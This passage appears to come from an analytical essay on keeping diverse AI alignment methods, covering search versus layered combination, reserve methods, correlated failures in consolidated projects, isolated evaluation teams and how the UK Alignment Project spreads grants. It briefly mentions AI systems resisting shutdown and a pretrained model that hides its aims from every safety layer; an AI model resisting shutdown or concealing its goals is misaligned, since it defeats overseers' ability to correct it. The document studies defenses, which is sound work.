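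An explanation might persuade them more than a good score would. Soares asks what would make truthfulness more likely than other properties to survive the turn. If a theory explained this and correctly predicted in advance which methods would survive a jump in ability, he would have a reason to take the theory seriously that a model's good behavior alone doesn't give him.

### Searching for sets

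Diversity in alignment research helps with search even when the goal is to combine complementary methods. Nobody knows which methods complement each other, so researchers have to find out. They are then searching for the best set of methods instead of the best single method.

This search can end in agreement without ending diversity. Suppose one group of researchers favors using A with C and another favors B with C. They test both pairs, find that A and C work better, and agree to use that pair. Their disagreement was transient, as it should be under the bandit models, and work on B can stop. Work on C can continue even though C is the weakest of the three, because A still fails in the same cases as before.

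However, the search may have no natural end. Even a complete table from the oracle of where each method fails would apply only to the systems it covered. If a new generation of models has different abilities, a pair of methods may stop covering each other's failures, and researchers will have to test combinations again.

### Methods in reserve

Dung and Mai also suggest that developers keep some methods in reserve, which is a reason for diversity separate from search and coverage. Their example is POST agents, a design by Thornley and colleagues for AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Dung and Mai cite some evidence of such resistance in current systems but think it is unclear whether and when it will become a serious problem. A developer who already has the best method for today's systems might still want the POST design ready.

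The value of a reserve method is roughly the chance that developers will need it, times the chance that they will notice the need in time, times the harm it would then prevent. If those chances are 20% and 50%, the method is worth about 10% of that harm, minus the cost of keeping it ready. It is worth almost nothing against the kind of sudden failure that Yudkowsky expects, because nobody would have time to switch. A method already in use can prevent the harm even if nobody notices that another method has failed.

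Keeping a method in reserve may not require a permanent team. Hasok Chang, in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, suggests that historians and philosophers can widen the range of scientific ideas by reviving abandoned ones. The bacterial theory of ulcers came back after decades of neglect. Good records and a few people who understand a method might be enough to restart it, but alignment researchers might not have decades to do so.

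### Rival theories and layers used together

Philosophers have also argued for lasting plurality in science. Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, describes a dispute from the early 1960s. Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists normally make progress by concentrating on a single framework until it runs into serious trouble. Paul Feyerabend objected that some failures of a theory become visible only when somebody develops a rival. His example was Brownian motion, the random movement of tiny particles in a fluid. He argued that physicists using only the thermodynamics of the time would never have discovered that this motion was a problem for it. They discovered this by working out the kinetic theory, which made testable predictions. Chang thinks the historical details are disputable but the general point is plausible.

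Feyerabend concluded that scientists should consider alternatives at any time, even when the accepted theory is doing well. His argument is about search, since rivals help researchers find errors, and it would no longer apply if an oracle could identify the best theory. But unlike Zollman's argument, it supports keeping rivals indefinitely. In the bandit models, scientists learn about an option only by using it, so an inferior option eventually becomes useless. If Feyerabend is right, scientists can learn about the best theory by working on a worse one, and they can never be sure that the search is finished. Something similar could happen with alignment methods, for example if researchers who study a model's internal patterns discover deception that human raters had missed.

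Chang defends two kinds of pluralism. Under tolerant pluralism, several systems of scientific practice coexist, each doing what it is good at. People within each system can be as single-minded as Kuhn wanted, provided they don't suppress the others. Under interactive pluralism, the systems also compete, borrow from each other and sometimes combine. Feyerabend noted that astronomers still used classical mechanics to calculate the motion of the outer planets long after physicists had replaced it as their best theory. Tolerant pluralism somewhat resembles coverage, since different systems are good for different jobs, but a layered defense uses all its methods on the same job. Interactive pluralism is closer to the case in which methods strengthen each other.

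Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, built a simulation inspired by Feyerabend. Their pluralist agents hold two theories of combustion at once. According to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so the burned material should lose mass. According to the oxygen theory, it should gain mass. Each agent has beliefs about what she would observe if each theory were true, and separately keeps a weight, a, for how well each theory has done. She turns the weights into probabilities:

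probability of oxygen = e^(a_oxygen) / (e^(a_oxygen) + e^(a_phlogiston))

After each observation, a theory's weight changes by the logarithm of the probability density it had assigned to what she saw. A long record therefore takes many observations to overturn. If 80 observations each moved the difference between the weights by 0.1 towards phlogiston, she would favor phlogiston by about 3,000 to 1, and she would need 80 equally strong observations in the other direction to return to even odds.

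In one experiment, 16 agents saw material lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. After a period of uncertainty, they switched to the oxygen theory. Monist agents, who have only one set of estimates, can adjust those estimates but cannot register a change of theory. In another experiment, four agents saw everything while 20 got only weak evidence of the change. When agents told each other which theory they favored, the 20 came to favor oxygen with near certainty. When agents shared only their predictions under each theory, the 20 moved towards oxygen more slowly than with no communication.

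The simulation illustrates that one person can hold several theories, so a field can have variety without a separate camp for each idea. It doesn't show that keeping an unpopular theory alive is worthwhile, as Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge, because both theories remained available throughout and the agents never chose their own experiments. The results also depend on a switch in the evidence that has no counterpart in the history of chemistry. Chang reads that history differently, and according to Chemistry World's review of his book on the subject, he concludes that chemists rejected phlogiston too early.

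People still combine rival theories differently from layers of protection. An agent who is unsure between the two theories can average their predictions. If the phlogiston theory predicts a mass change of −1 and the oxygen theory predicts +1, and she thinks them equally likely, her estimate is 0. This is a sensible hedge, because her squared error is always 1, while picking one theory at random would give an average of 2. But her estimate is wrong whichever theory is true. Two layers of protection don't average out, because the system is safe if either of them works. Failures also differ in what they imply. If burned material gains mass, that is evidence against the phlogiston theory in general, while a layer that fails in one condition can be as useful as before in all the others.

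Feyerabend's advice therefore suits the theories behind alignment research, such as the sharp left turn, better than it suits the methods. Only researchers who believe in the sharp left turn have much reason to test whether several methods fail together after a sudden gain in ability, but the result would matter to other researchers too.

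## Choices for a consolidated research program

Companies, universities, governments and charities currently decide separately which alignment methods to study. A consolidated program would put the agenda, funding or staff for this research under one project. Its managers would still have to choose what to fund and what to drop, and the right choice often depends on whether they want variety in order to find good methods or to combine them.

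### Proposals for a joint project

Most current proposals are for building AI jointly, with safety research as only part of the work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents a detailed plan modeled on Intelsat, the organization that countries set up to own a global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

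Forethought, a research organization, published an unfinished proposal for a joint AI project and doesn't currently plan to pursue the work. Nine democracies, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would found the project, and the US would hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban frontier AI training outside the project. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AI, in training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be.

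The main attraction for safety is that a project without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought thinks that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable, but it also lists reduced innovation, more bureaucracy and concentrated power as possible drawbacks. The plan leaves open whether there would be one contractor or several, which matters a lot for alignment research. If there were only one, the same engineers might apply every method to models from the same pretraining run.

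Other proposals borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to a 2017 speech by Gary Marcus and notes that it could still mean pooling resources to train frontier models, building socially useful applications, or doing fundamental research, perhaps on safety. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single European center, mainly to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs too much for any one European government or company.

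*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that such a center would become one more laboratory building models and, unless the others paused, would stay two or three generations behind them. If so, its alignment researchers would test methods on outdated systems, which is a serious handicap because several methods may fail as models become more capable. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, which is about safety research itself, recommends shared resources and coordination, but also a "mosaic scientific culture" and a focus broad enough to keep the field rich in ideas.

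A research program can merge its money, staff or agendas without merging all three. For example, one funder can coordinate spending across groups that share no code or employees, without giving every team the same way to fail.

### What a single funder can see

Suppose two foundations pay for the three methods in the earlier example, where A works in conditions 1 to 8, B in 1 to 7 and C in 7 to 10. While all three are in use, the foundation that supports A notices that B and C cover all ten conditions, and the foundation that supports B notices that A and C do too. Each correctly judges that its method has no marginal contribution, meaning that it adds no coverage to the other two, so both stop their funding. Only C is left, and coverage falls from 100% to 40%.

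A single funder can see the whole set of methods and avoid this mistake. But she can still make it if she reviews all her grants at once and cuts every method that adds nothing to the others. She has to cut one method, recalculate what the rest contribute, and only then consider cutting another.

A funder can also pay for exploration that individuals avoid. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that scientists explore less than would be best for their community, because whoever tries an unpromising method gives up more promising work, while everyone benefits from the results. The funder can pay most groups to work on promising methods and a few to stay with the others, so that researchers don't each have to keep switching. This is especially useful where switching requires new equipment or long retraining. Those few groups are less likely to make a celebrated discovery, so they may need longer grants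 or extra rewards.

If experts disagree about which methods are promising, the funder could award some grants by lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard. Suppose one in ten acceptable proposals depends on an assumption that the review panel dismisses. A panel that chose all 60 winners would fund none of them. If the funder instead drew 12 of the 60 at random from a large pool of acceptable proposals, it would have about a 72% chance of funding at least one. The lottery helps with search and also removes a possible cause of correlated failure, since one panel's blind spot no longer affects every grant.

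Public money might also pay for the expensive methods that competing companies are likely to skip, as Dung and Mai note. But a government project with close rivals would have the same reason to skip them, so Forethought's project would have this advantage only if its members obeyed the ban on training outside the project.

No funder would see all the research, because businesses pay for about 72% of research and development in the US. A public program can't calculate what a new method adds to the methods companies use unless it knows where those methods fail. The program could require contractors to publish their failures, perhaps after a delay to protect their commercial interests.

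### More reliable layers and a less safe system

Consolidation could make every method better and the combination worse. Suppose three separate projects each build one layer of protection. Each layer fails 10% of the time, and a shared cause that disables all three accounts for two of those ten points. One large project then takes over. With better staff and more computing power it halves each layer's failure rate to 5%, but the layers now have more in common, so the shared cause accounts for three of the five points. The common-cause formula gives these chances of a total failure:

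| Layers in use | Separate projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.65% | 3.04% |
| 3 | 2.05% | 3.00% |

The large project makes each layer twice as reliable, so a developer who uses one layer should welcome it. But a developer who uses three layers becomes nearly one and a half times as likely to suffer a total failure.

The three methods could come to share more causes of failure in several ways. Staff who move between teams bring the same assumptions with them. If all three methods start from one pretrained model that has learned to hide its aims, all three may face a problem that none was designed for. If one group of human raters supplies the judgments, their errors could affect every method that learns from them.

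The deterioration would also be hard to notice. With about 220 tests each of an old layer and a new one, the improvement would be twice its standard error. Showing equally clearly that the three layers now fail together more often would take about 2,200 tests of each combination. A developer who mostly tested the layers one at a time would conclude that everything was going well.

However, the result depends on how many failures the layers share. If shared failures had fallen in proportion to the rest, from two points to one, the chance of a total failure with three layers would have halved to about 1.0%. The large project gives no benefit once the shared cause accounts for about 2.05 points, or 41% of each layer's remaining failures. This share ranged from 7% to 40% in the hardware data that Littlewood cites. Anywhere in that range, consolidation would have lowered the chance of a total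 failure, though only slightly at 40%. The example assumes 60%, but nobody has measured the figure for alignment methods, so the example shows only that consolidation could raise the risk, not that it probably would.

If each layer fails 10% of the time, and two percentage points of that come from a cause all the layers share, the total failure rate is 2.05%. Halving each layer's failure rate without changing the shared cause would reduce the total only to 2.00%. Keeping each layer at 10% but reducing the shared cause to one point would reduce it to 1.07%. The project might therefore improve safety more by paying for a second pretraining run or a separate group of raters than by improving any of the methods.

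### Five decisions

A project that values variety only for search should often act differently from one that wants to combine methods:

| Decision | Variety for search | Variety for combination |
|---|---|---|
| When to end a line of work | When it is very unlikely to lead to the best method | When it adds less to the other methods than it costs |
| How to rank proposals | By likely success, and by how much a trial would teach | By marginal contribution |
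| How much teams should communicate | Freely, if someone pays for enough exploration | Freely about failures, but not while testing |
| Who integrates the methods | Nobody needs to | A team with access to all of them |
| What to do once one method leads | Move nearly everyone to it | Find out where it fails and fund what works there |

A long record of poor results is reason enough to drop a method if the project is searching for a single best one, but if it is combining methods, the decision also depends on which other methods it has and whether they still work. B adds nothing while A and C both work, but if A stopped working entirely on the next generation of models, B would add 60 percentage points to C. The project should therefore end work in a way it can reverse, and retest abandoned methods whenever a new generation of models appears.

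Once one method leads, researchers looking for the single best method should use it most of the time and try the others with a small probability, which they may reduce as evidence accumulates. Researchers who want to combine methods should pay more attention to the leader's failures, because only those cases can show whether another method adds anything. If the leader fails 1% of the time, 10,000 random test cases will include only about 100 failures. A project that collected these failures could test every candidate method directly on them.

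Competing companies might keep a collection of known failures private, while a consolidated program could share it with all its teams. The program would have to hold some cases back for testing, because a method trained on known failures may handle those without handling any others. The leading method's undiscovered failures may also be quite different from those in the collection.

Integration hardly matters in a search for a single best method, since developers can read the results and adopt the winner. A combination has to be built and tested, and the teams that invent methods may have little interest in doing this, because they get credit for a method that works and probably less for discovering that it interferes with another team's. Dung and Mai think frontier companies are well placed to study how debate could be added to normal training, because they already have the infrastructure.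 OpenAI similarly says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that frontier laboratories are uniquely placed to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute.

A company that integrates methods for its own products will tend to start with the cheap ones, which largely share the same weaknesses. A joint project could create an integration team that is required to try expensive combinations too. Because that team would write the code connecting all the layers, its mistakes could make several layers fail at once, so someone else should test the result.

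### Four teams working in isolation

Limiting communication between teams is a poor way to keep a variety of methods in the search for the best one. It helped in Zollman's simulations only when the methods were very hard to tell apart, and a funder can pay for exploration directly without hiding anyone's results. Combining methods requires teams to report failures openly. A team working on C can't know that its weak method is valuable unless the team working on A reports when A fails. But there is a good case for isolating teams from one another while they test their methods.

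The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration used several methods within one research program. It combines data from observatories around the world so that they work like one planet-sized telescope. In 2019 it produced the first picture of a black hole, a bright ring around a dark center in the galaxy M87. Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* that the scientists' overwhelming concern was to avoid announcing a ring that wasn't there. The collaboration divided the imaging work among four isolated groups so that no group's expectations would influence another's. It also varied the starting assumptions and the methods for turning the data into an image. The groups practiced on test data, then made their own pictures from the real data before comparing them.

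Working in isolation kept the groups from influencing each other toward the same false ring. A false ring could still have come from faults in the telescope data they all used, or from assumptions built into all their methods. The collaboration also processed the raw data in more than one way to guard against some of these problems.

Assumptions that every method shares are a concern in this kind of work. Galison and colleagues give the example of dark matter simulations, which consistently produce a sharp peak in density at the center of a galaxy. Observations conflict with this result, and some researchers argue that the simulations agree because of errors from their shared numerical methods.

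Requiring agreement also makes scientists more likely to leave out real features. Galison and colleagues note that the first picture may have omitted some outside the ring. If each of the four groups independently had a 90% chance of detecting a real feature, and the scientists reported only what all four detected, they would miss about 34% of real features.

The same reasoning applies to a project that releases a model only if four separate teams judge it safe. Dangerous releases would become much rarer, but if each team wrongly objected to 10% of safe models, the project would hold back about a third of them. The teams should choose their own tests and report before seeing each other's results. They should also avoid using the same or very similar AI judges, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

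The Event Horizon Telescope project isolated its four groups to keep their tests independent. The groups all studied the same object with the same data, and the project succeeded because they agreed. Isolating them didn't preserve rival theories of what lies at the center of M87. A consolidated program could therefore copy the project's way of checking results, but it would have to decide on other grounds how many methods to support.

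This kind of isolation also avoids much of the inefficiency that Rosenstock and colleagues criticize, because it lasts only until the groups have their results. After that, everyone can learn from all the data.

### How one fund spreads its grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. The grants total £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. This is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder,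 had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year, roughly a third of the Alignment Project's total.

The fund pools some of the field's money but leaves the field's researchers at separate institutions. One grant supports Scientist AI at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit. Another goes to economists who study how rules and incentives could shape the behavior of deployed AI systems, and a third goes to Stanford researchers who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more grants, one for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and one for a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

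AISI intended this wide spread of academic subjects. Its *Our priority research areas* sorts questions by discipline and calls for "a diversity of tools and perspectives". When AISI launched the fund, it said it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the field underrated. It also acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about debate and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) because its own teams and their collaborators had worked on those topics.

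Methods from different disciplines can still fail in the same cases. For example, an economist and a computer scientist might propose very different methods that both assume people can recognize a good argument. Choosing projects by discipline is closer to what Littlewood and Strigini call forced diversity than to tailored diversity, which would require knowing where the existing methods fail.

Under the five criteria in AISI's *How to apply*, reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. These criteria give some weight to marginal contribution, since an innovative proposal is at least different from existing work and a relevant one may fill a gap in knowledge. But they apply to one proposal at a time, and none covers whether a method would work where others fail or whether two applicants in the same round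 are betting on the same approach. The panel may have considered the overall balance anyway. However, each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, so the fund isn't quite a single funder looking at the whole set.

OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, for reasons that include both searching for methods and combining them. It says nobody yet knows which approaches will last, which is a reason to explore. It also wants independent teams to pursue "complementary approaches" and do "uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. However, OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection process, and the published selection criteria don't measure correlation.

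AISI could reply that many of these projects produce knowledge rather than methods, so they have no failure conditions to compare. A model of how misalignment arises might improve several methods without protecting anyone directly. Ranking projects by marginal contribution would also require a table of where each method works, and no such table exists.

A fund could begin much more simply, by asking applicants to name a condition in which current methods fail and theirs should work, and to say what result would prove them wrong. Dung and Mai ask something similar of researchers, who usually list a proposal's limitations without considering which other proposals share them.

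The fund may not be able to make the later decisions. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. With a single round, a funder can choose which lines of work to start, but it can't end the weaker ones later or redirect money once one method leads. AISI requires a final report from every project, so it could still compare where the resulting methods fail.
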